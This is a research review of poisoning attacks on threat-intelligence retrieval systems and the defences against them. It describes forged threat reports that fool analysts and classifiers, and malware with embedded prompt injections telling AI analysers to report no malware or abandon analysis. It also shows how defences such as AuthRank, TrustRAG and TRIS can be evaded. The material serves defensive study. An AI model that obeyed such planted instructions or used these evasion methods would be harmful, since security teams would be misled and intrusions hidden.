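In *The Weight of Evidence*, Wilson built a triage agent and altered one piece of evidence per trial. A single attacker-controlled field could change the verdict while the agent's reasoning remained coherent, so an analyst who reads the explanation may not notice the manipulation. Wilson recommends making wrongly closed alerts a higher monitoring priority than unnecessary escalations, which at least bring the case to a person's attention.

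## Tests of fake threat reports on analysts and classifiers, and reported cases

A forged threat report usually has to look genuine, unlike text hidden in a log, which only has to reach the model. The report must get past the people or software that decide which documents enter the knowledge base, and an analyst may read it when checking the source of an answer. Before security teams had RAG assistants, researchers had already begun testing whether generated reports could pass such checks.

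### Fake reports from a 2019 model

In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (2021), Ranade, Piplai and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on 1,000 articles from the news site Krebs on Security, 16,000 vulnerability records and 500 technical reports on attack groups. They then gave it the first sentence of a real text and let it write the rest. In one case, the opening sentence described APT41 as a state-sponsored espionage group, and the model placed the group, which is Chinese, in Moscow.

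Ten security professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, each labelled 56 texts as true or fake without looking anything up. Half the texts were real and half were generated fakes, and nobody saw both a real text and its fake counterpart. They labelled 79% of the fakes and 74% of the real texts as true. The paper's text gives their accuracy as 36.8%, but its table shows 266 correct labels out of 560, or 47.5%. The lower figure seems to count only the 206 real texts they labelled correctly, which are 36.8% of 560, and omit the fakes they identified.

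The participants therefore did no better than guessing and tended to believe whatever they read. The fakes they caught contained more language errors than the ones they missed. They usually accepted grammatical text even when it linked unrelated products and attack methods. Current models make few language errors, so that clue is mostly gone. However, an analyst at work can look up APT41 in ATT&CK within a minute, and the test did not allow such lookups.

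Ranade and colleagues also tested a pipeline that builds a knowledge graph by extracting entities and relations from reports, much as GraphRAG does when it indexes documents. They fed it a fake text about the SolarWinds hack, a major breach at a maker of network-monitoring software. The pipeline recorded "clicks an icon" and "connect the service" as methods used in the hack. A query for the hack's attack methods then returned four results, two of them from the fake text.

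This was a single example, so it gives no success rate, and an analyst would probably find those two entries odd. The false facts were whatever GPT-2 happened to write. The researchers did not test attacks on particular facts, such as making a chosen IP address look harmless, and left them for later work.

### Later tests on people and detection software

*Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected* (2025), published in Future Generation Computer Systems, reports a similar result from a crowdsourced test. Annotators could not distinguish generated threat intelligence from genuine texts, whether or not they had a background in computer science. The researchers also used the generated texts to compare detection methods and released the collection, because no public dataset of fake threat intelligence existed for this purpose.

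Pietrzak, Mączka and Niemiec (2025), in *What if, Behind the Curtain, There Is Only an LLM?*, tested whether people and software could tell generated texts from human-written ones. They trained TinyLlama, a model small enough to run on a desktop computer with one graphics card, and mixed 50 of its most realistic outputs with 50 texts by human authors. They asked 11 cybersecurity students and 10 professionals which were which, and gave the same texts to four chatbots and a detector they had trained.

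| Judge | Generated texts identified | Real texts recognised | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students and professionals (average) | 43% | 57% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 66% | 52% |
| Llama 4 | 40% | 92% | 66% |
| Trained detector | 100% | 68% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78% | 92% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 82% | 87% |

The participants labelled 57% of the generated texts as human-written, the same share as for the real texts. Experience helped little. A student got the best score, 61%, and eight of the ten professionals judged at least half of the generated texts to be real.

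The trained detector was 98.5% accurate on texts similar to its training data, 88.5% on output from TinyLlama without the extra training, and 84% on the 100 texts in the table. The 84% figure may be too high because the researchers used those same 100 texts to help choose the detector's design. The detector switches between two models depending on a text's length, and the researchers kept this design partly because the larger model was useless on those texts when used alone.

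A detector with these error rates would be hard to use on a threat feed. If ten of 1,000 incoming texts were generated, the detector would catch all ten but also flag about 317 of the 990 real ones, so only about 3% of its warnings would be correct.

A more basic problem with using such detectors against poisoning is that they detect machine-written text, not false claims. Threat-intelligence teams now use AI to help write many honest reports, so a filter that removed all generated text would discard accurate intelligence. It would also miss false reports written by hand.

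The tests also removed information that analysts normally have, such as who published a report and whether anyone else has confirmed it. The generator in a RAG system may lack this information too if it receives only the retrieved passages. Unlike the chatbots in the test, which were warned that some of the texts were generated, a model answering an analyst's question gets no such warning unless someone adds a screening step.

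### Attacks on a filter for security news

A system that collects posts and articles automatically needs software to decide which ones concern security. In *False Alarms, Real Damage*, Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025) attacked this kind of filter, a text classifier in a threat-intelligence extraction pipeline, not a question-answering system. They combined earlier designs into a five-stage reference pipeline.

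| Stage | What happens | Attack studied |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Software gathers posts, blogs, vendor reports and vulnerability records | The attacker posts fake text here |
| AI analysis | A classifier keeps security-related text, and other models extract names and relations | Evasion: the classifier accepts irrelevant text |
| Monitoring and validation | Accepted items appear on a dashboard, where analysts confirm or reject them | Flooding: fake items bury the real ones |
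| Threat scoring | The system ranks threats by severity and urgency | None tested separately |
| Action | Teams search the results, and confirmed items go into the classifier's training data | Poisoning: fake items corrupt the next version of the classifier |

The main target was a neural network that Bessani, Ferreira and others had built to recognise security-related tweets. For the evasion attack, Shafee and colleagues started with 11,074 real security tweets from 2016 to 2018. They identified the three most influential words in each, then had GPT-4o rewrite the text around those words so that it no longer concerned security. One example turns a notice about remote code execution, a serious kind of flaw, into an announcement of a "Remote Configuration Expansion" module, while keeping the abbreviation RCE and a score of 10 out of 10.

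They refined the prompt over five rounds, judging each version by the classifier's output. They then repeated the attack on passages from threat reports. The table shows how often each classifier labeled the fake text as security-related.

| Classifier | Tweets, first prompt | Tweets, refined prompt | Threat-report passages | Longer passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised neural network | 87% | 97% | 97% | 96% |
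| GPT-4o | 51% | 75% | 81% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 51% | 68% | 74% | 69% |

GPT-4o accepted three-quarters of the tweets it had disguised. The specialised network did even worse, probably because it relied more on vocabulary and format than on meaning.

The 97% for tweets excludes fakes removed in a preliminary check. Three security professionals removed 1,340 of the 11,074 fakes because they did not resemble security text, and the network accepted 9,402 of the remaining 9,734. The accepted fakes were 85% of all those GPT-4o had written. The professionals knew all the texts were fake and judged only their style, so the check did not test whether analysts would believe them.

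For the flooding attack, the researchers added two kinds of text about security. They had GPT-3.5 write ten paraphrases of each real tweet, and the network accepted 88% of the 110,740 paraphrases. They also swapped details in real tweets for others of the same type, such as one product or kind of malware for another, and the network accepted 82% of these 23,547 texts. The accepted texts were correctly classified as security-related, so the harm would come from their volume. Shafee and colleagues did not measure how analysts coped with that volume.

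In the poisoning attack, the researchers labelled the 9,402 successful fakes as genuine security texts and added them to the classifier's training data over seven rounds. The F1 score fell from 0.93 after the first 500 fakes to 0.90 after 4,500 and 0.57 after all 9,402, when the classifier missed about half of the real security tweets. At least one of the intermediate figures looks wrong, because the fifth round shows fewer missed tweets than the fourth but also a lower recall.

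The attack relied on analysts approving a large number of fake texts, and the experiment assumed that they had approved every one. By the end, nearly half the texts labelled as security-related were fake, so a team that checked even a small sample of its training data would probably have noticed.

### What carries over to retrieval systems

RAG systems that import text from open sources also have to filter what they let in. Checking only whether a text is about security offers little protection, because forged advisories are about security too. The most relevant figure for RAG is therefore the 82% for tweets with swapped details, rather than the 97% for disguised irrelevant text. An announcement about a configuration module might clutter a knowledge base, but it would rarely cause a wrong answer to a security question. A real warning with the wrong product name could cause one, and its wording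 would probably place it close to the genuine warning in a vector search.

Flooding a RAG system could also take fewer fakes than flooding a dashboard, where thousands of them take up an analyst's time. In top-*k* retrieval, a handful of paraphrases of one false claim could fill most of the results for a single query, as the five planted texts did in PoisonedRAG.

The decline in the classifier's F1 score does not carry over to RAG, because attacks on RAG leave the model's weights unchanged. An attacker needed thousands of fakes to damage the classifier but only one to five to change an answer in the retrieval experiments. The feedback loop is still relevant if a team saves approved summaries in its knowledge base, because a false claim that an analyst approved once could return in later answers as the organisation's own work.

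### Malware that carries text for AI analysts

Outside the laboratory, the clearest evidence that attackers are trying to manipulate security models comes from malware. Analysts increasingly use language models to explain what a suspicious program's code does. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a Windows program, apparently named Skynet by its developer, that someone uploaded to VirusTotal in early June 2025. The program contained a message telling any model that read the code to forget its instructions, act as a calculator and report that it had found no malware.

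The message failed when Check Point tested it on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both models continued their analysis. The program looked unfinished and may have been an experiment, since it set up resources it never used and printed the stolen data on the screen. The failure is consistent with the laboratory results on logs, in which direct commands were among the least successful kinds of hidden text.

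A year later, SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) reported a more elaborate attempt in a working Mac backdoor. The researchers attributed the backdoor with high confidence to a group of operations aligned with North Korea. It could steal browser data and passwords and let its operator run commands. It also contained 38 fake system messages about expired access tokens, full disks, memory failures and other errors. Their formatting imitated the markers an analysis tool might use to separate its instructions from the file it is examining.

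The messages were meant to make the model stop, shorten or refuse its analysis, not to make it declare the file safe. Whether that would help the attacker depends on how the security team handles failed analyses. If its system sends them to a person, the trick could draw attention to the malware. If it drops them or tries again later, the attacker gains time.

SentinelLABS does not report testing whether the messages worked. VirusTotal's conventional scanners had not detected the file when SentinelLABS published its findings, but the fake messages did not target those scanners. Imitating log structure worked in Pandey and Bhujang's tests, which makes the method plausible, although they used an older model and much shorter texts.

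SentinelLABS also mentions two related cases. The security company Socket found that a password stealer used in Hades, a software supply-chain attack, began with a fake prompt injection to confuse AI-assisted analysis. Leaked code for the Shai-Hulud malware contained a special string intended to stop Anthropic's Claude Code from examining it. SentinelLABS does not report whether either attempt succeeded.

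In all four cases, the attackers targeted a model that read the malicious file itself, so they did not need to alter a threat report or database, or get a retriever to select their text. These cases show that some malware developers now expect a language model to examine their work, but the cases are evidence of indirect prompt injection rather than knowledge-base poisoning.

### False claims in shared sources

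Older cases are closer to poisoning, although they did not target language models. Ranade and colleagues cite one reported by McAfee's threat researchers, in which an attacker made altered versions of a ransomware sample and uploaded them to VirusTotal. Without breaking into any other organisation's systems, the attacker caused detection systems that imported VirusTotal's data to classify the altered files as members of that ransomware family.

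Criminals also spread false information about their own activities. Shafee and colleagues describe forum users who repeatedly claimed major data breaches or sold supposedly new collections of stolen data that turned out to be invented or recycled. News media and threat feeds sometimes repeated the claims before anyone verified them, which wasted defenders' effort. The sellers may have wanted only money or attention, but a RAG system that imported those feeds would have stored the claims alongside genuine reports.

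State-backed attackers have also posed as members of the security community. In January 2021, Google's Threat Analysis Group discovered a campaign against security researchers that used fake accounts and blog posts about software exploits. Ranade and colleagues describe this as an attempt to draw researchers away from credible sources. Someone who can maintain a convincing security blog could also use it to publish a false report for an assistant to retrieve.

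| Case | Source of the report | Result | Retrieval system involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered ransomware on VirusTotal | McAfee, cited by Ranade and colleagues | Detection systems misclassified files | No; the tools imported shared data |
| False breach claims on forums | Shafee and colleagues | Some media and threat feeds repeated them | None reported |
| Fake accounts and security blogs | Google, cited by Ranade and colleagues | No effect on AI answers reported | None reported |
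| Skynet malware | Check Point Research | Failed against two models | No; the models read the code |
| Gaslight malware | SentinelLABS | No test reported | No; aimed at models reading the file |
| Hades malware | Socket, cited by SentinelLABS | No result reported | No; aimed at models reading the file |
| Shai-Hulud malware | SentinelLABS | No result reported | No; aimed at Claude Code |

### Why poisoning could go unreported

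None of these cases is a confirmed poisoning of a threat-intelligence assistant in use. In the January 2026 revision of their paper, Shafee and colleagues note that confirmed attacks of this kind on threat-intelligence platforms are "rarely disclosed publicly". The lack of confirmed public cases is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

If an assistant blames the wrong group for an intrusion, the victim might never suspect an attack, because an ordinary error is the obvious explanation. Most respondents to Bromiley's survey had already seen AI guidance mislead their team. To prove an attack, an investigator would need to know which passages the model received for that answer and what the source contained at the time. Many systems may not keep such records, and an attacker can edit or delete a blog post after the attack. In graph-based systems, the false claim may remain only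 in a description that no longer includes its source, as He found with LightRAG.

The known cases were also easier to discover than knowledge-base poisoning usually would be. Malware developers hide messages in files that people upload to VirusTotal, where many researchers can search them, and a command to ignore instructions is easy to recognise. A false report in a company's private knowledge base leaves no public sample and need not contain any suspicious phrase. Public reports therefore probably overstate how often attacks use hidden instructions rather than false facts.

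There are also reasons to think successful poisoning is still uncommon. Most organisations in Bromiley's survey did not yet call their AI deployment mature, and an attacker usually cannot tell which sources a particular assistant retrieves. Intruders can already mislead analysts in older ways, such as by copying another group's tools.

A lack of public reports would establish little about how many poisoning attacks have occurred. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators identify and publish one attack in every hundred, independently of the others. The chance that *n* attacks produce no public report is then 0.99ⁿ, which is 61% for 50 attacks and 5% for 300. At that rate, a lack of reports would be good evidence against thousands of attacks but almost no evidence against a few dozen.

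## Trials of defences for threat-intelligence retrieval

A genuine first report of a new threat resembles a forged one. No other source confirms it yet, and it may contradict older reports because attackers change their methods. Writing style doesn't distinguish them either, since anyone can copy the format and vocabulary of a vendor's report. A defence that removes unconfirmed claims will therefore remove some of the most valuable intelligence along with the forged reports.

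AuthRank and RAG-H, two defences designed for threat intelligence, are meant to overcome this by checking a document's source as well as its content.

### How AuthRank scores documents

*AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025), first released as RAGRank, adapts PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages by the links they receive. In AuthRank, a document gains authority when later documents build on it.

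Threat reports seldom cite one another explicitly, and when one does, it may be only to refute the other. The researchers therefore used a language model, Gemma 2 27B, to infer citations. The model compares two documents and scores from 0 to 1 how far one continues or applies the content of the other. To save time, it compares only pairs whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.5. A document can cite only older documents.

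PageRank then gives each document *dᵢ* an authority score:

α(*dᵢ*) = (1 − β)/*n* + β Σⱼ (*w*ⱼᵢ / Σₖ *w*ⱼₖ) α(*dⱼ*)

Here *n* is the number of documents, *w*ⱼᵢ is the strength of the citation from *dⱼ* to *dᵢ*, and β is 0.85. The first sum covers the documents that cite *dᵢ*. Every document gets the same small amount of authority, plus a share of the authority of each document that cites it. A document's authority is split among the documents it cites in proportion to the strength of each citation.

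The system then adjusts each score in two ways. Once a document's age *t* passes a set period *r*, the system multiplies its score by 1 − λ(*t* − *r*). The researchers measured age in months and set λ to 0.01, so the multiplier falls by one percentage point for each month past *r*. The system then adds the author's credibility, which is the average score of that author's earlier documents, and rescales the totals across the collection to run from 0 to 1.

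When an analyst submits a query, the retriever first selects the 2*k* most similar passages instead of *k*. It re-ranks these by AuthRank score and passes the top *k* to the language model, with their scores and an instruction to take the scores into account. Selecting by similarity first keeps out documents that are authoritative but irrelevant.

### A small graph worked by hand

The following example returns to Ferrolatch, the invented malware family. Suppose an analyst asks who operates it, and the collection holds five documents:

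- A, a vendor's original report on the operators, 20 months old
- B, a follow-up that cites only A
- C, a bulletin that cites A with strength 0.6 and B with strength 0.3
- P, a poisoned post that names the wrong group
- N, a genuine first report that a new group has taken over the malware.

P and N both contradict the older account, so they cite nothing and are not cited. We assume that *r* is 12 months, only A is older than this, and no author has written anything else in the collection.

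Each document starts with 0.15/5 = 0.03. Citations only point back in time, so the graph has no loops and the scores can be calculated from the newest document to the oldest:

C = P = N = 0.03

B = 0.03 + 0.85 × (0.3/0.9) × 0.03 = 0.0385

A = 0.03 + 0.85 × [0.0385 + (0.6/0.9) × 0.03] = 0.0797

A is eight months past the limit, so time decay reduces its score to 0.0797 × 0.92 = 0.0733. The table shows the final scores, first with N by an unknown author and then with N by A's author.

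| Document | Score after time decay | Final score, N by an unknown author | Final score, N by the author of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: original report | 0.0733 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| B: follow-up | 0.0385 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| C: bulletin | 0.0300 | 0 | 0 |
| P: poisoned post | 0.0300 | 0 | 0 |
| N: genuine new report | 0.0300 | 0 | 1.00 |

Suppose *k* is 2 and the four most similar passages come from A, B, P and N. If N's author is unknown, the generator receives A and B. The defence keeps out the forgery, but the answer is still wrong because it names the old operators. If N's author also wrote A, the generator receives N and A and can report the change.

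Only author credibility can make a brand-new report rank above a forged one, so a trusted author's name is valuable to an attacker. An attacker could also publish accurate posts for months to build a reputation, or publish later posts that support the false one. Jia and colleagues list author spoofing and "authority farming" as attacks they have not tested.

AuthRank does prevent one way of abusing the scores, because it has no links with negative weights. An earlier system, ClaimTrust, allowed such links, which an attacker could use to push a genuine document down the ranking.

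### AuthRank on general and threat-actor questions

Jia and colleagues first tested AuthRank on MS MARCO with one to five poisoned documents per question. It improved accuracy by about 10–15% in most cases. MS MARCO has no dates or authors, so this trial tested the citation scores without time decay or author credibility, the two features meant to help new reports.

For the threat-intelligence trial, researchers built a collection of about 300 excerpts from security companies' articles, news stories and Wikipedia. They wrote five questions about well-known attack groups and ten poisoned passages for each.

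| Question | Correct answer | Poisoned answer | Top correct source and its score | Highest poisoned score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cozy Bear's affiliation | Russia | China | Wikipedia, 0.92 | 0.31 | Correct |
| What kind of organisation Fancy Bear is | State-sponsored | Independent firm | CrowdStrike blog, 0.87 | 0.29 | Correct |
| Lazarus Group's targets | Finance and cryptocurrency | Education and open-source software | Wikipedia, 0.85 | 0.33 | Correct |
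| Scattered Spider's purpose | Crime | Testing companies' security | None retrieved | 0.22 | No answer |
| Meaning of "Scattered Spider" | Criminal group | Desert spider | Cyware blog, 0.94 | 0.25 | Correct |

In the fourth case, the poisoned passages filled every place in the first round of retrieval, so there were no better passages for re-ranking to promote. The model declined to answer because all the scores were low. An attacker who can plant 2*k* similar passages can therefore still prevent a correct answer.

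These questions are easier than the ones a SOC would worry about. The groups have been famous for years, and a language model could probably answer from its training alone that Cozy Bear is Russian. The researchers do not report how the undefended system answered the five questions, so it is unclear how many answers AuthRank changed. Wikipedia was the top correct source for two of the questions, but anyone can edit its pages, so a false edit to a highly ranked page might benefit from that page's authority.

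### A blog post that clears a domain in advance

In the second case study, which concerns a new threat, an attacker registers a domain for a planned malware campaign. Before the attack, a blog post appears under the name of a fictional security executive. It says an investigation found the domain was a harmless update server for a browser extension, and it recommends suppressing alerts about the domain.

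Some of the supporting evidence in such a post could be true. For example, the post notes that no scanner on VirusTotal flags the domain, as one would expect if nobody has yet used it in an attack.

When the researchers asked about the domain, the undefended system ranked the blog post first, with a similarity of 0.84, and answered that the domain was benign. With AuthRank, the post's authority score of 0.05 pushed it below a genuine document with a similarity of 0.68 and an authority score of 0.21. The system then answered that it did not know whether the domain was malicious.

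That is the right answer, but the system might also have answered that it did not know if an honest blog post had warned about the domain. A post whose author was new to the collection would have had no citations and no credibility. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and note that first disclosures matter most in threat intelligence, but they did not measure how often AuthRank suppresses genuine ones.

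There is also no obvious cut-off score that separates trustworthy documents from untrustworthy ones. The genuine document that ranked first in this case scored 0.21, which is lower than the top score for a poisoned passage in each of the five earlier questions. Errors in the graph may add to the problem. The researchers found that Gemma sometimes linked genuine documents to malicious ones, largely because the malicious ones also contained true statements.

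The researchers acknowledge that both case studies are demonstrations rather than measurements. They also assumed an attacker who did not know about the authority scores, and they did not compare AuthRank with defences that examine content.

### RAG-H and its missing measure

Ceraku, in *RAG-H*, a paper from the 2026 European Conference on Cyber Warfare and Security, combines an authority score like AuthRank's with checks at other points. The system has four stages:

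- Ingestion: the system checks digital signatures, required fields and the reputation of the source, then rejects the document, admits it with a low-confidence label or admits it normally.
- Retrieval: it selects a shortlist by similarity and re-ranks it by how well other documents support each one. Sources gain or lose reputation as analysts confirm or reject their reports.
- Generation: it deletes lines that match known patterns of prompt injection, and the model checks its own answer.
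- Operation: it decides whether an action can go ahead automatically or needs an analyst's approval.

Ceraku tested this on 300 documents, 90 of them poisoned, based on material from MITRE and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Scripts generated 100 queries of the kind analysts ask, and GPT-4o mini answered each using five retrieved documents.

The median share of poisoned documents among those retrieved fell from about 0.6 without the defence to about 0.4 with it. Picking documents at random from this collection would give a share of about 0.3, so even the defended system retrieved poisoned documents more often than chance would. Two poisoned documents in five may be enough to change an answer.

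Accuracy was lower with the defence than without it on both the clean and the poisoned collection, and poisoning reduced it more in the defended system. An answer counted as correct only if it contained the right ATT&CK or CVE identifier and cited retrieved evidence. Refusals counted as errors, and Ceraku attributes the decline to this. The explanation is plausible, but because cautious refusals and wrong answers were scored alike, the accuracy results don't show whether the defence made the answers safer.

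Ceraku concludes that combining checks at ingestion and retrieval gives the largest reduction in the Poison Impact Rate, the paper's main measure, but reports no figures for that rate. The experiments compare only the complete system with an undefended one, so they cannot show how much each stage contributed.

The defended system was faster overall because it often stopped early and returned a short refusal. Its extra retrieval checks took only milliseconds. Ceraku simulated the analysts' feedback and did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence. Some of the rules for deleting suspicious lines came from studying poisoned documents, so they may work less well on attacks written by someone else.

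### Four general defences and their costs

Other researchers have developed defences that were not designed specifically for threat intelligence. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which has a model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence that removes clusters of suspiciously similar passages, then compares the rest with what the model already knows.

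*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) puts three filters between the retriever and the generator. *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) controls the flow of information so that the model that writes the answer never reads the retrieved documents.

The table gives a typical result for each defence. The tests used different attacks, models and questions, so the rates cannot be used to rank the defences. None of the four teams used security data.

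| Defence | Attack success rate without and with the defence | Test | Added cost | Test against an attacker who adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | 80%, 15% | Current-affairs questions, one poisoned passage in ten | 1.2 to 3.7 times the response time | Proof covers any attack with a limited number of poisoned passages |
| TrustRAG | 73%, 9% | Natural Questions, one planted text | 2.1 to 2.3 times the response time | More varied false texts |
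| TRIS | 67%, 3% | Natural Questions, five planted texts | About 12 milliseconds, or 15 to 19 seconds with all three filters always on | Attacker who rewords the copied question |
| Cordon-MAS | 27.5%, 2.1% | Average of five general, scientific and financial collections | 2.2 times the response time, 2.8 times the price | Three strategies, including documents that support each other |

A defence's running time also depends on how researchers run the models. Zhou and colleagues found that RobustRAG needed 11 model calls per question and took 11 to 12 times as long as ordinary RAG, a much larger slowdown than Xiang and colleagues had measured.

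### Checks for agreement between passages

RobustRAG is the only one of the four with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose it answers a multiple-choice question by taking one vote from each of ten retrieved passages, one of which may be poisoned. If six of the nine genuine passages lead to the right answer and three lead to the runner-up, the right answer is three votes ahead. The poisoned passage has only one vote, so its wording cannot change the result.

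With one poisoned passage in ten, this guarantee covered 69 to 71% of multiple-choice questions but only 26 to 38% of questions that needed a short written answer, because for those the system has to combine keywords instead of counting votes. The guarantee disappears when half the passages are poisoned. It also requires useful genuine passages to outnumber poisoned ones, which may not be the case in the first days of a new threat.

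By default, the keyword rule for short answers keeps a keyword only if it appears in at least a fifth of the answers, with the required number capped at three. Passages with nothing relevant do not count. If ten passages produce answers, a keyword must appear in at least two of them. But if only one genuine report and one forged report are relevant, the threshold is 0.4 answers, so keywords from both pass and the model has to choose between them.

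Cordon-MAS divides the work among four agents. The first turns the documents into short structured claims, removing hidden instructions and persuasive wording. The second scores each claim for risk, the third decides whether there is enough evidence, and the fourth writes an answer from the approved claims. Yu and colleagues separated the agents because warning a single model did not work well enough. A single model told to look for contradictions and ignore suspicious information still endorsed the false claim in 24% of cases, compared with 34% without the warning.

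The second agent calculates a claim's risk as

*R* = *I* × (1 − *S*)

where *I* is how much the answer depends on the claim and *S* is the share of claims about the same subject, from other documents, that agree with it. It rejects any claim with a risk above 0.65.

This formula fits a genuine first report as well as it fits a poisoned document. In the Ferrolatch example, the claim that a new group has taken over has no support, so *S* is 0. If *I* is 0.9, the risk is 0.9 and the agent rejects a true claim. If an attacker plants several posts that agree with one another, *S* might rise to 0.6. The risk of each false claim would then be 0.36, and the agent would accept them all.

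Yu and colleagues tested this kind of collusion, and it got past the second agent 70.3% of the time. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, the attack success rate was 2% in the main test of 50 questions. In a later sample of about 100, it was 46.9% with the same design and 26.5% with an improved one. The researchers consider the larger sample more reliable.

### Checks for traces of the attack

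Some filters look for signs of how an attacker made a text instead of checking its claims. TrustRAG's first step relies on false passages written for the same question usually resembling one another. It splits the retrieved passages into two clusters by their embeddings and uses word overlap to avoid discarding genuine ones.

The clustering step needs at least two planted texts to work. On Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B, clustering alone reduced the attack success rate to between 2% and 19% when there were several planted texts, but only to 50% when there was one. Clustering therefore offers little protection against a single forged report, which is arguably the more realistic attack on a threat-intelligence system.

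The most effective filter in TRIS compares the first 20 words or so of each passage with the question. Alone, it cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 67% to 4%, because that attack copies the question into the text it plants. Bin Munir and colleagues then had the attacker reword the question. The planted texts still reached the top 50 results almost every time, and the attack succeeded on 32% of questions with the first two filters in place. Adding the third filter, which uses a language model, reduced this to 15%.

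TRIS also discards many genuine passages. One filter groups the retrieved passages into clusters and keeps only the largest. In the test with reworded questions, it removed an average of 17 of the 50 passages per query on Natural Questions. The attacker had planted only five, so on average at least 12 of those removed were genuine. This does little harm when dozens of passages contain the answer, but for a new threat, the filter could remove the only good report.

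The filter needs a fairly large number of passages to work. When the retriever returned only five, attacks succeeded on 85 to 93% of questions.

Bin Munir and colleagues describe one planted passage that got through all three filters. It imitated the style of the genuine Wikipedia article and differed only in the answer. In threat intelligence, a close equivalent would be a forged advisory that copies a real one but changes the affected version.

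### Checks against the model's own knowledge

Adding TrustRAG's second step reduces the success rate of attacks with a single planted text from 50% to 9%. In this step, the model writes out information about the question from its training, compares it with the retrieved passages and uses whichever seems more reliable.

In tests with a 100% poisoning rate, TrustRAG still answered 83% of Natural Questions correctly. The planted texts could hardly have supplied those answers, so they must have come from the model's training, which would not cover malware that first appeared last week.

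Bin Munir and colleagues tested this weakness with ten questions about events after the model's training ended. The third TRIS filter returned no verdict on any of them, so it removed neither genuine nor poisoned passages. The first two filters removed all 30 planted texts. This is encouraging, but the researchers do not report a test that combines new events with an attacker who rewords the question, which would disable the third filter and weaken the second.

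Yu and colleagues' improved version of Cordon-MAS also checks whether a claim is plausible given the model's background knowledge. This check accounts for the fall from 46.9% to 26.5% on SciFact. In security, it could count against surprising but true reports, such as a new way of breaking into a product that experts considered safe.

Comparisons between these defences need some caution, because some may have tested simplified versions of TrustRAG. In tests by Yu and colleagues, attacks succeeded 26.0% of the time against TrustRAG and 27.5% of the time with no defence. But they describe TrustRAG as scoring consensus between sources, and Bin Munir and colleagues describe it as a learned trust score. Neither description matches the clustering design that Zhou and colleagues published. With its language-model check switched on, TrustRAG did about as well as TRIS against reworded attacks in a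 test of only 30 questions.

*Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) develops source-based scores further by combining a graph of documents with feedback, as RAG-H does. It compares its method with ReliabilityRAG, which looks for a set of retrieved documents that do not contradict one another. If an attacker has planted enough consistent reports to outnumber those published by honest researchers, that set could consist mostly of false reports.

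### The price of doubting a report

Cordon-MAS prevents some wrong answers by refusing questions, but it refused 40% even when the collection contained no poisoned documents, leaving the analyst without an answer. It answered 78 to 86% of the rest correctly, so about 49% of all questions received a correct answer, compared with about 53% for ordinary RAG. The main difference is that when ordinary RAG failed to give a correct answer, it usually gave a wrong or incomplete one without warning.

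Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common forged reports are. Suppose a team receives 100 first reports of new threats in a month and two are forgeries. A system that treats every unconfirmed report as unreliable would stop both forgeries but delay 98 genuine warnings. If one of those warnings concerned a flaw that criminals were already exploiting, the delay could do more harm than either forgery.

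A false report that a domain is harmless can hide an intrusion, while a false report that it is dangerous usually wastes time or blocks a legitimate service. A system could therefore let a single unconfirmed report raise an alert but never close one. Tsegai and colleagues' triage design similarly required stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. AuthRank and RAG-H, by contrast, give an unknown source the same low score whether it raises an alarm or dismisses one.

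### Human approval of high-impact actions

RAG-H leaves its most consequential decisions to people. Ceraku divides the system's output into three classes:

| Output | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | Threat summary, explanation of an indicator | The system logs it automatically |
| Advisory | Recommended countermeasure | An analyst must approve it |
| Critical action | Blocking an address, isolating a computer | An analyst must approve it, and the evidence must pass a threshold |

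The system also sends a case to an analyst if the overall trust score is too low or if it detects a contradiction. These checks could stop a poisoned answer from shutting down a server. They offer less protection when the attacker wants defenders to do nothing. An explanation that a domain is harmless belongs to the informational class, so it would need no approval if the trust score were high enough. Such an explanation could still lead an analyst to ignore an intrusion.

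Approval also works only if the analyst examines the evidence. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research from aviation, medicine and the military showing that people tend to accept automated advice without checking it, especially when their attention is stretched. A SOC analyst with thousands of alerts a day works under those conditions.

Ceraku's system gives the analyst a short explanation of why the evidence supports the proposed action. According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can make people rely on a system too much, but they help when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. Asking people to decide before they see the system's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. If the answer were poisoned, the explanation would probably cite the forged report, so an analyst would need an independent source to discover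 the error.

The practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* ranked over-reliance above hallucination (invented facts) as a concern, and most wanted to keep a person in the loop. The interviews collected opinions and did not measure how well people catch errors.

None of the defence trials described here measured whether analysts reject poisoned recommendations. Ceraku lists tests with practising analysts as future work. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* proposes an experiment in which senior and junior analysts triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model, while researchers vary the model's explanations, citations and confidence levels. Basing some of the model's answers on a planted false report would show how often a human approval step stops an attack and how often analysts wrongly reject a genuine warning.
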